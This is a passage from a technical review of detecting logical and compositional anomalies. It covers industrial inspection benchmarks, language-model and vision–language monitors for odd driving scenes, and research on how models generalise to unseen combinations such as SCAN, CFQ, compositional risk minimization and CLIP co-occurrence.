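On this benchmark, SALAD and LogiCo now detect logical and structural anomalies about equally well on average. SALAD does so without hand-labeled parts or settings for each product, though it still relies on large pretrained segmentation models and artificial violations. Finer part maps raise LogiCo's scores to 97.1% on logical anomalies and 96.2% on structural ones. The highest score on logical anomalies, 98.7%, comes from a version of SALAD that uses PSAD's part maps, which depend on human labels.

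Improving ordinary detectors has not been enough. Dinomaly, a recent detector, reached 93.0% on structural anomalies in Zhang and colleagues' tests but only 73.7% on logical ones. The successful methods represent parts explicitly or train on wrong arrangements, and several do both.

The ranking of the leading methods is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues reran CSAD and SALAD and measured logical AUROCs of 92.6% and 91.7%, while Efe and Temizel measured 97.7% and 96.4%. The differences between the two sets of results are larger than most of the differences between the best methods.

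### Changing the lighting or the background

MVTec LOCO keeps the camera and lighting steady. Efe and Temizel tested what happens when these vary. They randomly assigned each test image to one of seven conditions: unchanged, darkened by 20%, 40% or 60%, or with its contents shrunk by 5%, 10% or 15%. None of the changes adds, removes or exchanges a part.

CSAD's logical AUROC fell from 97.7% to 68.1%, and SALAD's from 96.4% to 62.3%. PatchCore, which was much worse on the original images, fell from 75.4% to 65.7% and ended ahead of SALAD. The classifier trained on edited images fell only from 94.9% to 94.1%. Its training had included similar changes in brightness and size, but a version trained without them still reached 92.5%.

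The two strongest older methods failed for different reasons. SALAD often ranked images correctly within one condition but gave dark images higher scores overall, so no single threshold worked for the mixture. An operator who measures the lighting could use a separate threshold for each level. Most of CSAD's drop, about 23 of 30 points, occurred even among images with the same change, so separate thresholds can't fix it. Efe and Temizel simulated these changes digitally, and real low light would also add camera noise and uneven shadows.

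In *VID-AD*, Nakata, Zou and colleagues (2026) photographed ten scenes, each with two rules about quantity, length, type, placement or relations between objects. The rules stay the same across five conditions: a plain background, two distracting backgrounds, low light and blur. Huang and colleagues compared detectors on this dataset, with 50 normal training images for each scene and condition. PatchCore averaged 50.3%, which is chance level. CSAD reached 87.8% on the plain background but 76.1% on a background of cables.

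Huang and colleagues' own method, EviRef, averaged 92.1%. It separately scores the area of each part, the relative positions and sizes of each pair of parts, and the CLIP embedding of the whole image. When they built the reference data only from images with a plain background and tested on the other four conditions, the AUROC of the embedding score fell by 11.4 points, while those of the area and pair scores fell by 3.4 and 2.4. The measures of arrangement therefore held up better under new conditions than the measure of appearance, provided the program could still identify the parts.

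One scene in VID-AD contains ropes whose colour must match a colour word printed on a label. A mismatch is a new combination in the strict sense, because the colour and the word are each familiar. EviRef reached an AUROC of only 72.9% on this scene, even with a component that reads the word and compares it with the rope. That component raised the average over all ten scenes by 3.2 points, and the entire gain came from the ropes, so without it the AUROC for the ropes must have been about 41%, worse than chance. EviRef's other scores measure areas, positions and overall appearance, but not whether the colour matches the word.

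### What carries over to open environments

A factory decides in advance on a small number of valid arrangements. Three juices and three icons can be paired in nine ways, and three of those pairs are correct. MVTec LOCO has about 350 training images per product on average, so each correct pair can appear about a hundred times, and a pair that never appears is almost certainly wrong. The travel survey sample, by contrast, lacked most of the valid combinations.

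The list of parts is also fixed. CSAD's grid and LogiCo's part names have no equivalent for a street where any object might appear anywhere. Even a small change from the factory setup can cause false alarms. EviRef gave a normal tray of cookies, turned about 45 degrees, a higher anomaly score than 86% of the defective trays, because its measurements depend on a fixed viewpoint.

*Component-aware anomaly detection framework for adjustable and logical industrial visual inspection* (2023) distinguishes anomalies, which depend on the distribution of the data, from defects, which depend on what people have decided to reject. In MVTec LOCO the two coincide because every unfamiliar arrangement in the test set breaks a manufacturing rule. An input monitor for a driving system or a medical model, however, may flag a new arrangement that is valid and that the model handles correctly.

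The part-based methods are therefore most likely to transfer to tasks that resemble factory inspection, such as checking a tray of surgical instruments against a fixed packing list. Other settings require broader knowledge of what belongs together than a product specification provides. *LADBench* (2026) addresses that harder task with images whose faults violate physical or social common sense, and it gives no stated rules to check them against.

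## Asking a language model whether a scene makes sense

Traffic law fixes the colour of a stop sign and a product specification fixes the label on a juice bottle, so a designer can write rules for both, but nobody can list everything that may appear together on a street. Some researchers therefore ask a language model whether a scene could mislead the driving system, relying on the general knowledge the model learned from its training text.

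*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes two incidents involving Tesla cars that supplied the standard test cases. In one, a car's autopilot disengaged because of a truck carrying inactive traffic lights. In the other, cars braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. All of these objects are familiar, and the cars arguably detected the lights and signs correctly. The trouble came from the relation between objects, because the lights were on a truck and the stop signs were on billboards. Researchers call such scenes *semantic anomalies*.

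### From image to verdict

In the method of Elhafsi and colleagues, the object detector OWL-ViT checks the camera image twice a second for matches to a prepared list of phrases, which pair objects with settings such as "near the road" or "on the bridge". A relation missing from the list cannot reach the language model.

The program inserts the detected phrases into a prompt for text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI language model. For each phrase, the model answers four questions: whether the object is common on the road, whether it can influence the vehicle, whether the vehicle can drive safely near it, and whether it can cause an unsafe manoeuvre. The model then classifies each object, and finally the whole scene, as normal or anomalous. The prompt contains a worked example in which a pedestrian carries a bright green balloon that the car might mistake for a green light.

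Elhafsi and colleagues tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator. They built 16 scenarios with a stop sign on a billboard or poster, 18 with a traffic light on a truck, and 15 with a strange object such as an elephant or a boat in the next lane. Another 20 contained ordinary signs and lights. The anomalies made the simulated car stop in dangerous places, such as the middle of an intersection.

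The table compares the language model with two older detectors. One, SCOD, estimates how uncertain the car's object detector is, and the other applies the Mahalanobis distance to the object detector's activations. The first three numeric columns give recall.

| Detector | Sign on billboard | Light on truck | Strange object | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 94% | 84% | 100% | 22% |
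| SCOD | 13% | 63% | 7% | 7% |
| Mahalanobis | 31% | 47% | 67% | 21% |

The comparison favours the language model. In drives without any anomaly, it flagged about 32% of the observations, while the thresholds limited the other two detectors to 5%. Looser thresholds would have raised those detectors' recall. The scoring also inflates recall, because a single alarm while the anomaly is in view counts as a detection. If an anomaly stays in view for five seconds, the monitor has ten chances to flag it. The language model's false alarm rate in drives with anomalies was 12%. A monitor that raised alarms at random at that rate would detect 72% of such anomalies.

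A second test gives better evidence that the model can judge relations. When Elhafsi and colleagues replaced the object detector's output with correct descriptions, recall rose to 100% and the false alarm rate fell to 8%, so most of the mistakes had come from the detector's output.

The older detectors are still useful for catching the object detector's own mistakes. SCOD flagged 80% of them at a false alarm rate of 46%, while the language model flagged 9% at a false alarm rate of 42%. A language model that receives only the object detector's list cannot detect errors in that list.

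### Two standards of novelty

A scene can be unlike a particular system's past data, or it can be odd by general knowledge. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that checks for both, one after the other.

The first stage turns a text description of the scene into an embedding e and compares it with stored embeddings from normal operation. Its simplest score is

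s(e) = −max over stored embeddings eᵢ of cos(e, eᵢ),

where cos is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction. This is a nearest-neighbour detector for descriptions. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the scores that normal observations get when the program compares each with the others. If the score exceeds it, a larger language model reasons about whether the anomaly is dangerous and chooses a response.

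In a test with a real drone, somebody put a computer keyboard on the ground near the landing site. The stored observations contained no keyboard, so the first stage raised an alarm. The language model correctly decided that the drone could land anyway.

Suppose instead that a delivery car passes the same stop-sign billboard every day, and its stored observations include that billboard. The first stage finds a near-identical match and raises no alarm, while a judge that uses general knowledge may still classify the billboard as a hazard. Sinha and colleagues store only observations from safe operation, so a match is some evidence that the car handles the billboard safely. A match with ordinary training data would not provide that evidence.

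Under the first standard, new surroundings can cause many false alarms. With image embeddings from CLIP, the detector's false alarm rate in CARLA was 5% when the stored images covered the test routes. When Sinha and colleagues removed the images of those routes, the rate rose to 57%, although the streets contained nothing a person would find strange. Text leaves out most visual differences between streets, and with text embeddings from Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter language model, the rate rose only from 5% to 19%.

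### A pedestrian outside a crosswalk

A scene can be ordinary by general knowledge and still be one that a system's designers did not provide for. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test vehicle operated by Uber struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) records that she was walking a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The road was dry and lit by street lights.

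According to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive, the NTSB found that the system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. It repeatedly changed its classification of her and did not predict that she would cross, because Uber had not programmed it to react to jaywalkers. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. KPBS (2019) also reports that Uber had not designed the braking system to avoid an imminent collision. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to monitor the driving system and the road.

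These findings show a gap in the design, but not that an input monitor would have prevented the death. A language model might have classified the scene as normal, since people often cross roads outside crosswalks.

### Newer and faster judges

In more recent systems, a vision–language model examines the image itself. Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, tested more than 30 such models on real road photographs, half of which were anomalous. They first asked each model one yes-or-no question, whether the scene was anomalous. GPT-5 missed almost a quarter of the anomalies and took nearly half a minute per image.

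SAVANT first has the model describe four aspects of the scene separately: the street, the signs and signals, the movable objects, and the weather and light. The model then judges the image together with these descriptions. The method raised the recall of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 62% to 90%, but it needs five queries per image.

To make the check faster, Brusnicki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, to give the verdict directly. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Runwal, Gajare and colleagues instead sped up Cosmos-Reason1, an existing 7-billion-parameter robotics model, without training it for the task. The table lists the results.

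| System | Recall | Precision | Seconds per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one question | 70% | 94% | 24.9 |
| GPT-5, one question | 77% | 88% | 28.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, SAVANT with tuned prompts | 90% | 87% | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training | 48% | 55% | 1.74 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, after training | 91% | 97% | 0.08 |
| Cosmos-Reason1, on video | 77% | 38% | 0.49 |

The trained Qwen model is both the fastest and the most accurate in the table, but its test resembled its training. Gemini proposed the labels for both sets of images, and two people reviewed and corrected them. The model has therefore learned one dataset's definition of an anomaly, which also includes weather and road conditions, and the test does not show how it handles kinds of combinations absent from that dataset. Its false alarm rate of about 3% would also be a burden in use, because a car that checked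 one image per second would flag more than 100 ordinary images an hour.

Runwal and colleagues used clips of developing road hazards from practice material for the British driving test. Their monitor flagged 84 of 180 normal stretches of video, a false alarm rate of 47%. Storing the model's weights in a 4-bit format called NF4 saved another 0.05 seconds but cut recall from 77% to 11%. The clips do not test the billboard or the truck, so the results are weak evidence of how well the monitor detects new combinations in particular.

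### Where mistakes enter

The scene description that a language model judges may leave out an object. In an example from *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025), GPT-4o described a truck carrying a traffic light without mentioning the light, and then classified the truck as normal.

The description may list every object but omit the relation that makes the scene unusual, such as a truck carrying a traffic light. Gemini 2.0 Flash found 62% of the anomalies from the image alone, but only 40% from its own free-form description of the image. Descriptions of the four separate aspects raised this to 92%, but the false alarm rate rose from about 10% to about 38%.

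An object detector can also report a relation that isn't there. OWL-ViT often labelled real stop signs in CARLA as "an image of a stop sign", so its labels didn't distinguish a real sign from one pictured on a billboard. The best text-embedding detector of Sinha and colleagues was 70% accurate with this raw output and 94% accurate after they corrected the descriptions. Mistral's 5% false alarm rate on familiar routes also depends on that correction.

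Even with a usable description, the language model may flag ordinary things as dangerous. In the 2023 tests, text-davinci-003 flagged "building by the road" because the building could block the car's view. It also took "house on the sidewalk" to mean that a house was obstructing the way. Yet it once accepted a stop sign on a billboard, on the grounds that an autonomous car should be able to obey stop signs. Changing the order of the objects in the prompt reversed the building and billboard verdicts, so neither verdict was stable.

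A model can also raise a correct alarm for the wrong reason. GPT-4o flagged another truck with a traffic light because the truck was badly aligned on the road. This counts as a success when measuring recall, but an operator who relied on the explanation would look for the wrong problem.

The last difficulty is delay. In the drone tests, GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds on average to reason through a scene, and a car at 50 km/h covers about 260 metres in that time. The embedding check using a small language model took about 0.05 seconds on the drone's computer, including object detection.

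Sinha and colleagues' flight controller continuously plans routes to several emergency landing areas. When the fast check raises an alarm, the drone follows a path that keeps all of these areas reachable until the slower language model has chosen one. In 500 simulated flights, the drone always reached the chosen area. A controller that planned emergency routes but ignored the language model's delay succeeded in 23% of flights, and one that waited for the answer before planning succeeded in 15%. The areas are guaranteed to stay reachable only if the answer arrives within the time allowed, which was 1.5 seconds in these simulations. Even GPT-3.5, the faster model in the hardware tests, averaged 3.1 seconds when it reasoned step by step.

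### Odd scenes and wrong actions

An alarm about a strange scene may not mean that the system will fail. Elhafsi and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm that had to put coloured blocks into bowls. In 250 trials they added an object that resembled a block or bowl, such as a spatula with a square purple head beside purple blocks. The language model flagged 86% of these objects, compared with 16% of objects that looked nothing like either.

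The robot failed in 52% of the trials with a flagged look-alike and in 68% of those with an unflagged one. The second group has only 34 trials, so the difference may be chance, but the alarms clearly did not pick out the trials in which the robot failed. The robot also failed in about 30% of trials with no extra object, often by reaching for empty parts of the table, and a description of the scene does not reveal such errors.

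*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) therefore evaluates the car's action together with the scene. A vision–language model predicts from the early part of a video whether the car should continue, slow down, stop or wait. The monitor then compares this prediction with the car's estimated motion. If the model recognises that a stop sign is part of a billboard, it predicts that the car should continue, so a full stop triggers an alarm. Driving past the same billboard doesn't trigger an alarm, even though the scene is just as unusual.

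On 235 artificially generated clips, this two-step method caught 77% of the wrong actions with a false alarm rate of 12%. The same model caught 54%, with a false alarm rate of 7%, when it judged the whole video in one step. In a variant with hand-marked decision times, the two-step method caught 65 of 70 needless reactions to harmless objects but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, such as a fire hose lying across the road. The median processing time was 46.9 seconds per clip, although most clips last five seconds, so at this speed the method suits reviewing recorded drives.

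## When models fail on unseen combinations

The simulated robot arm failed about as often with objects that the language model had accepted as with those it had flagged, so the strangeness of a scene was a poor predictor of failure. Researchers can measure failures on unseen combinations more directly by controlling the training data. They train a model on some combinations, hold out others for testing, and make sure that every part of a test input occurs somewhere in training. A model that handles the held-out combinations shows *compositional generalisation*.

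### Commands and database queries

The best-known early test is SCAN, which Lake and Baroni introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). It pairs 20,910 commands in simple English with the action sequences that carry them out. "Walk twice" means WALK WALK, and "look left" means LTURN LOOK. The word "after" reverses the order, so "look left twice after walk" means WALK, LTURN LOOK, LTURN LOOK.

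| Command | Correct actions | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| walk | WALK | Training |
| walk twice | WALK WALK | Training |
| look left | LTURN LOOK | Training |
| jump | JUMP | Training |
| jump twice | JUMP JUMP | Testing |

In this test, "jump" appears in training only by itself, while the other verbs also appear with all the modifiers. Anyone who understands "walk twice" and "jump" can follow the command "jump twice". When Lake and Baroni split the commands at random between training and test, the recurrent networks of the time got more than 99% right, but they got at best about 1% of the new "jump" commands right.

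Holding out "turn left" in the same way gave much higher accuracy, about 90%. Lake and Baroni explain that LTURN also occurs in the answers to commands such as "walk left", so the networks had been trained to produce it inside longer sequences. JUMP had appeared in training only as a complete answer. A support count would not distinguish the two cases, because it would be zero for both "jump twice" and "turn left twice".

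SCAN's split depends on somebody choosing a word to hold out. Keysers and colleagues replaced that choice with a measurement in *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2020). Their dataset, CFQ, pairs questions about films with database queries. They call the building blocks of an example *atoms* and the ways of joining them *compounds*. If pₖ is the share of item k in the training data and qₖ its share in the test data, the Chernoff coefficient is

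C_α = Σₖ pₖ^α · qₖ^(1−α).

It is 1 when the two distributions are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. The two divergences are

atom divergence = 1 − C₀.₅, computed on atoms,

compound divergence = 1 − C₀.₁, computed on compounds.

Suppose the training data consist of "walk twice" and "jump thrice" in equal numbers, and the test data of "walk thrice" and "jump twice". All four words are equally common in both sets, so the atom divergence is 0. No compound occurs in both, so the compound divergence is 1. If the two test compounds made up 10% of the training data, the compound divergence would drop to 0.21. With an exponent of 0.5 instead of 0.1, it would be 0.68. Keysers and colleagues chose the smaller exponent because they care more about whether a compound occurs in training than about how often it does.

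They kept the atom divergence at or below 0.02 and searched for splits with the highest compound divergence. Three neural architectures, including the transformer that underlies today's language models, averaged over 95% accuracy on random splits and under 20% on these splits. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) points out that the measure uses only the inputs or only the outputs, so it doesn't measure how hard it is to get from one to the other.

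Later methods did much better on both benchmarks. With *least-to-most prompting* (Zhou and colleagues, 2022), a language model first breaks a command into simpler ones and then solves them in order. Given 14 worked examples, the model solved at least 99% of SCAN commands on every split, and a variant of the method set a new record on CFQ. However, the examples show how to break a command down, so people supplied part of the rule. In 2023 Lake and Baroni trained a network on many automatically generated language tasks, and it could then learn a new task from a few examples. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis, in *Disassociating Performance from Compositional Feature Learning*, object that such a network may simply have learned what the generated tasks are like.

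A high score on SCAN or CFQ by a current language model would be hard to interpret, because both benchmarks have been public for years and a model trained on web text may have seen the answers. The more informative experiments train a model from scratch or use one whose training data anyone can search.

### Filling in the missing cell

Sometimes the seen combinations determine the unseen one. Suppose these are average blood pressures in patients who take neither, one or both of two drugs:

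| | Without drug B | With drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Without drug A | 150 | 142 |
| With drug A | 140 | ? |

Drug A lowers the pressure from 150 to 140, and drug B lowers it from 150 to 142. If the effects add up, the missing value for both drugs together is 140 + 142 − 150 = 132. We could also calculate it from a different known rule. For example, if each drug multiplies the pressure by a fixed factor, the value is 140 × 142 / 150, or about 132.5.

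But some drugs strengthen each other. Nitrates and sildenafil each lower blood pressure, and together they can lower it dangerously. If A and B interact like this, the missing value might be 95, even though the other three cells are unchanged. We therefore can't tell from those three cells whether the drugs interact. The rule for combining their effects has to come from elsewhere, such as pharmacology or similar drugs for which all four cells are known.

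Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, extend this inference from numbers to whole images. In their running example, Waterbirds, each photograph shows a waterbird or a landbird against water or land, and one of the four combinations is missing from training. Their guarantee has several conditions. Images of a given combination must look the same in training and in use, so that only the frequencies of the combinations change. Every single attribute value must occur in training. The images must also follow an *additive energy distribution*,

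p(x | z) = exp(−E₁(x, z₁) − … − E_m(x, z_m)) / Z(z),

where x is the image, z lists its m attribute values and Z(z) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each energy Eᵢ is low when the image fits the value zᵢ. The formula allows a penalty for not looking like a waterbird and another for not looking like land, but none that applies only to waterbirds on land.

The last condition concerns which combinations are missing. Write each combination as a list σ(z) of zeros and ones, with one place for every possible attribute value. A missing combination z lies in the *discrete affine hull* of the seen ones z⁽¹⁾, …, z⁽ᵏ⁾ if there are weights αᵢ, positive or negative, with

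σ(z) = Σᵢ αᵢ σ(z⁽ⁱ⁾) and Σᵢ αᵢ = 1.

For Waterbirds, the missing "waterbird on land" equals "waterbird on water" plus "landbird on land" minus "landbird on water", the same sum as for the blood pressures. Mahajan and colleagues prove that if a classifier of the matching form fits the training distribution perfectly, and we know how often each combination occurs in use, we can derive the correct probabilities for every combination in the hull. They also prove that this guarantee cannot extend beyond the hull.

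With two attributes, each seen pair links a value of one attribute to a value of the other, and a missing pair lies in the hull if a chain of links joins its two values. Suppose red and blue each occur only with squares and circles, while green and yellow each occur only with stars and triangles. No chain joins red to stars, so red stars are outside the hull. Counting combinations per value would not reveal this gap, because every value occurs in two.

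The hull can grow quickly as combinations are added. If each of m attributes has d values and d is large enough, a random sample of at least 2c(md + d log d) combinations puts all dᵐ possible combinations in the hull with probability above 1 − 1/c. For ten attributes with ten values each and c = 10, the formula gives about 2,500 combinations out of ten billion.

An earlier paper, *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023), derives its own sufficient conditions. Mahajan and colleagues say that the proofs in this line of work assume each combination produces one fixed output, whereas their own proof allows a combination such as a waterbird on land to produce many different images.

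Ordinary training does not produce a classifier that can infer an unseen combination, even when the training data contain enough information to do so. A classifier trained to predict complete combinations gives the unseen one a probability of zero because it never appeared in training. Compositional risk minimization (CRM) trains a classifier that adds up one energy term per attribute. It then uses the training images to calculate a correction for the missing combinations and treats all combinations as equally likely.

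Mahajan and colleagues tested this by deleting one combination at a time from standard datasets. For each deletion, they measured a classifier's accuracy on the combination it handled worst. The table shows the average of these accuracies over the deletions. CelebA contains photographs of faces, MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and CivilComments contains online comments.

| Dataset | Ordinary training, one missing | CRM, one missing | Ordinary training, none missing | CRM, none missing |
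|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 43.0% | 78.7% | 62.3% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 39.0% | 81.8% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| MultiNLI | 7.5% | 58.7% | 68.0% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.9% | 67.9% | 61.0% | 70.0% |

CRM uses attribute labels that ordinary training ignores, which accounts for some of its lead. Logit correction, an older method that uses the same labels, reached 75.5% on Waterbirds with one combination missing, close to CRM's result, but only 57.4% on CelebA. On NICO++, which has 360 combinations, some missing from the start, CRM reached only 40.3%, compared with 35.3% for ordinary training. The real images may not follow the additive formula, and no classifier fits its training distribution perfectly.

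### How much evidence a network needs

A network may also learn from examples that two parts of an input are interchangeable. Suppose Ana's mother is also Ben's aunt, and a network that isn't told this learns to answer questions such as "Where was Ana's mother born?" If the training data give the same birthplace for Ana's mother and Ben's aunt, that is some evidence that the two descriptions refer to the same person. After learning who employs Ana's mother, the network could then infer who employs Ben's aunt.

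*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park et al., 2025) defines this formally. Two fragments are *functionally k-equivalent* if they occur in at least k shared contexts in the training data and give the same result in every context they share. An unseen input lies within the *k-coverage* of the data if a chain of substitutions between equivalent fragments connects it to a training input. For k = 1, "Ana's mother" and "Ben's aunt" are equivalent if the training data contains a single question asked about both, with the same answer.

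The test of this definition replaced names and relations with 50 arbitrary symbols and random rules, so that a network could not use any other regularity. In the first step of the task, two symbols determine a hidden intermediate result, which corresponds to Carla. In the second step, that result and a third symbol determine the answer. In the main test set, both steps had occurred in training but the three symbols had never occurred together, so every input had a support count of zero.

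With 10,000 training examples, a small GPT-2 network learned these inputs much faster when more shared contexts supported them. Inputs with little support still lagged after long training. On a control set in which at least one of the steps had never occurred in training, accuracy stayed at chance, about 2%. Even 5,000 examples gave every input in the main test set at least one shared context, so one was not enough in practice.

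Chang and colleagues also derive how much data a learner of this kind needs to get every such input right. For n symbols and k required contexts, the number of training examples must grow roughly as n^c, with

c = 2.5 − 0.5/k.

The exponent is 2.25 for k = 2, and the measured value was 2.26. Doubling the number of symbols therefore requires nearly five times as many examples, while the number of possible inputs grows eightfold. The exponent was almost the same for networks with 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters, so larger networks still needed more combinations as the number of symbols grew.

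Some tasks remain hard even when the training data contains most of the combinations. One example is a task whose answer also depends directly on the second symbol. In the family example, the answer would then depend on whether the word was "mother" or "aunt", so knowing that both descriptions refer to Carla would no longer be enough. Chang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 50,000 of roughly 61,000 possible inputs for such a task, and it still failed on many of the rest. It reached 96% accuracy only after 36,000 passes through the data. Having the network write out the intermediate result first reduced the data needed for longer chains, but it did not remove this problem.

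Real language has regularities that these random rules exclude, so the exponents don't apply to ordinary text. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) also treats coverage as a matter of degree and extends the analysis from small networks to the pretrained language models Gemma 3-1B and Llama 3-8B.

### More images or more combinations

Collecting more data helps only if the new data contain new combinations. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) separated the effect of more data from the effect of more combinations by training image classifiers on grids of attribute pairs, such as colour and digit. Each attribute has n values, and each value occurs in k training combinations. A grid with n = 3 and k = 2 has six seen pairs and three unseen ones.

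On that grid, the classifiers were almost perfect on seen pairs, but their accuracy was 27% to 95% lower on unseen pairs. In every dataset, accuracy fell relatively little for at least one attribute. For example, it fell 3% for the orientation of a shape, but about 78% for coloured digits. The losses would probably have been larger if Uselis and colleagues had not chosen the version of each classifier that was most accurate on the test pairs.

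They then quadrupled the number of images with n = 3 and k = 1, and the gap stayed between 60% and 80%. This is expected with such a grid. If every 7 in the training data is red and nothing else is red, a network can identify a 7 by its colour without making a training error. Adding more red 7s doesn't change that, but adding even one green 7 would make the shortcut produce an error.

Training on more combinations helped, and Uselis and colleagues describe three phases. With fewer than 10% of the combinations in training, the networks had not learned to tell the attribute values apart reliably. From about 25% to 75%, the activations contained enough information to identify each attribute, and accuracy on unseen pairs was 60% to 80%. Above 75%, accuracy on unseen pairs exceeded 90% on most datasets.

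In the last phase the embeddings were nearly additive, meaning the vector for a red 7 was close to the sum of a vector for "red" and a vector for "7". Uselis and colleagues prove that if embeddings are perfectly additive and the attribute vectors are sufficiently independent of one another, two combinations per value are enough to train a linear classifier that generalizes to all the others. But such embeddings are hard to get, since the networks in these experiments formed them only when trained on most of the grid.

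Pretraining on large image collections provides part of this structure. Uselis and colleagues tested the additivity assumption on CLIP and on DINOv2, a network trained on images without captions, using two combinations per value. On every dataset, the best model identified at least one attribute with over 90% accuracy. CLIP did best on colours and DINOv2 on shapes, but neither was perfect. A classifier trained on the models' embeddings still improved as more combinations were added to its training data.

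### Object frequency and pair frequency in CLIP

Some versions of CLIP were trained on public collections of captioned images, so researchers can count how often two objects appeared together in the training data. Two studies from 2025 did this, and their findings seem to conflict on whether those counts matter.

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, selected photographs and captions from two standard collections whose objects had all occurred in CLIP's training data but never all together. CLIP succeeded if the right photograph for a caption, or the right caption for a photograph, was among its ten best matches. It found photographs about as well for these new combinations as for known ones, but was slightly worse at finding captions.

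CLIP's success could be predicted from how common the individual objects were in its training data, averaged with a geometric mean. An object with a million training images and one with a hundred have a geometric mean of 10,000, the same as two objects with 10,000 images each. One rare object therefore lowers the prediction sharply. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that CLIP has learned each object separately and that rare objects, rather than rare combinations, limit its performance.

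Their definition of a new combination is broad, however. A photograph of a dog, a ball, a bench and a kite counts as new if no training image had all four, even if every pair of them was common. They acknowledge that counting partial combinations remains an open question. They also counted an object as present only if the caption mentioned it. Captions often omit background objects, so some of the "new" combinations had probably occurred in training images. A photograph can also be easy to find if one distinctive object is enough to identify it.

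*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (Qu and Xie, 2025) looks at pairs directly, using pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of the ratio of observed to expected frequency that Das and Schneider use for categorical records. Qu and Xie generated images for 200,000 pairs, each an ImageNet object and something else, and asked CLIP to name the ImageNet object. Accuracy rose with PMI (correlation 0.97) and was 14 percentage points lower for the 5% of images with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest. A much larger CLIP model narrowed the gap only from 14.8 to 13.4 points.

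Because the image generator might have drawn unusual pairs badly, Qu and Xie also pasted small pictures of other things into ImageNet photographs, so that the main object was always photographed rather than generated. The correlation fell to 0.75, but the gap was still 10 points. Training CLIP on such edited photographs reduced the gap to 1 point on other edited photographs but made little difference on the generated images. The network had apparently learned to cope with pasted pictures rather than with unusual pairs.

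The two findings are compatible. CLIP can often recognise objects it never saw together, but it recognises objects more reliably when it has seen both often and when they usually occur together. Retrieval within the top ten matches may also be too easy a test to reveal an effect of 10 to 14 points.

### Correct answers without reusable parts

High accuracy on one set of held-out combinations does not guarantee success on another. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis showed this with small pictures of a single coloured shape on a black background. A network receives a picture and an instruction, and must draw the result exactly. One task uses instructions to move the shape up or left, and the other uses instructions to rotate it by 90 or 180 degrees.

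Two shapes, two colours and two instructions give eight combinations, four of which are in the training data. In the moving task, these four are a red square moving up and three combinations that differ from it in one respect: a blue square moving up, a red cross moving up and a red square moving left. Three of the held-out combinations differ from the nearest training example in one respect, and the fourth, a blue cross moving left, differs from every training example in at least two. All eight combinations lie in the discrete affine hull of the four training combinations, so if the parts combine additively, a learner with that assumption built in could infer the rest.

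Among standard networks, a transformer drew about 40% of the three nearer combinations correctly in the moving task, and two older architectures drew at most 10%. None of these networks drew any blue cross moving left correctly. A network designed to separate objects from their background also failed. But a network that Dimitriadis and Samothrakis designed reached 100% on all the held-out combinations.

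This network builds its output by copying pixels from the input, so the researchers could trace where every pixel came from. It rearranged entire rows and columns of the picture, including the background, instead of learning to find the shape and move it, because its design allows no other kind of operation. This gives the right result when there is only one shape on a plain background. On the rotation task, where shifting rows and columns rarely works, it failed, like all the other networks, on the combination furthest from training.

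Moving whole rows is a valid way to solve the task as posed, so the network's 100% score is real. But this method would fail if a second shape had to stay in place, because shifting the rows moves both shapes. A developer who had tested only single shapes would have no warning of this. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* cites findings of the opposite mismatch, in which a network can represent the parts separately internally and still fail to combine them correctly.

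### Comparing support counts with error rates

A monitor that flags combinations with a support count of zero is a good error detector for some models and nearly useless for others. On the three-by-three grids, the classifiers made almost no mistakes on seen pairs, so flagging the unseen pairs would catch practically every error. On larger grids with more than 75% of the combinations in training, accuracy on unseen pairs was above 90% on most datasets, so at least nine in ten alarms on those datasets would flag a correct answer.

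PMI correlates strongly with CLIP's average accuracy (0.97), but it would be a weak alarm for errors on individual images. Qu and Xie describe their gap of 14 points as a relative difference of 30%, which means that CLIP misnamed at least about four in ten objects even in the most familiar pairs. An alarm on the 5% of images with the lowest PMI would therefore catch at most about 7% of all errors, compared with 5% for flagging the same number of images at random.

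Models also fail on combinations they have seen. When Mahajan and colleagues left all four Waterbirds combinations in the training data, models trained the ordinary way still misclassified 38% of examples from the worst combination. In CelebA the figure was 48%. A monitor with a threshold of 1 would never raise an alarm on either dataset. On CivilComments, deleting a combination lowered accuracy on the worst combination by only 5 points, so most of the errors had little to do with whether a combination was missing.

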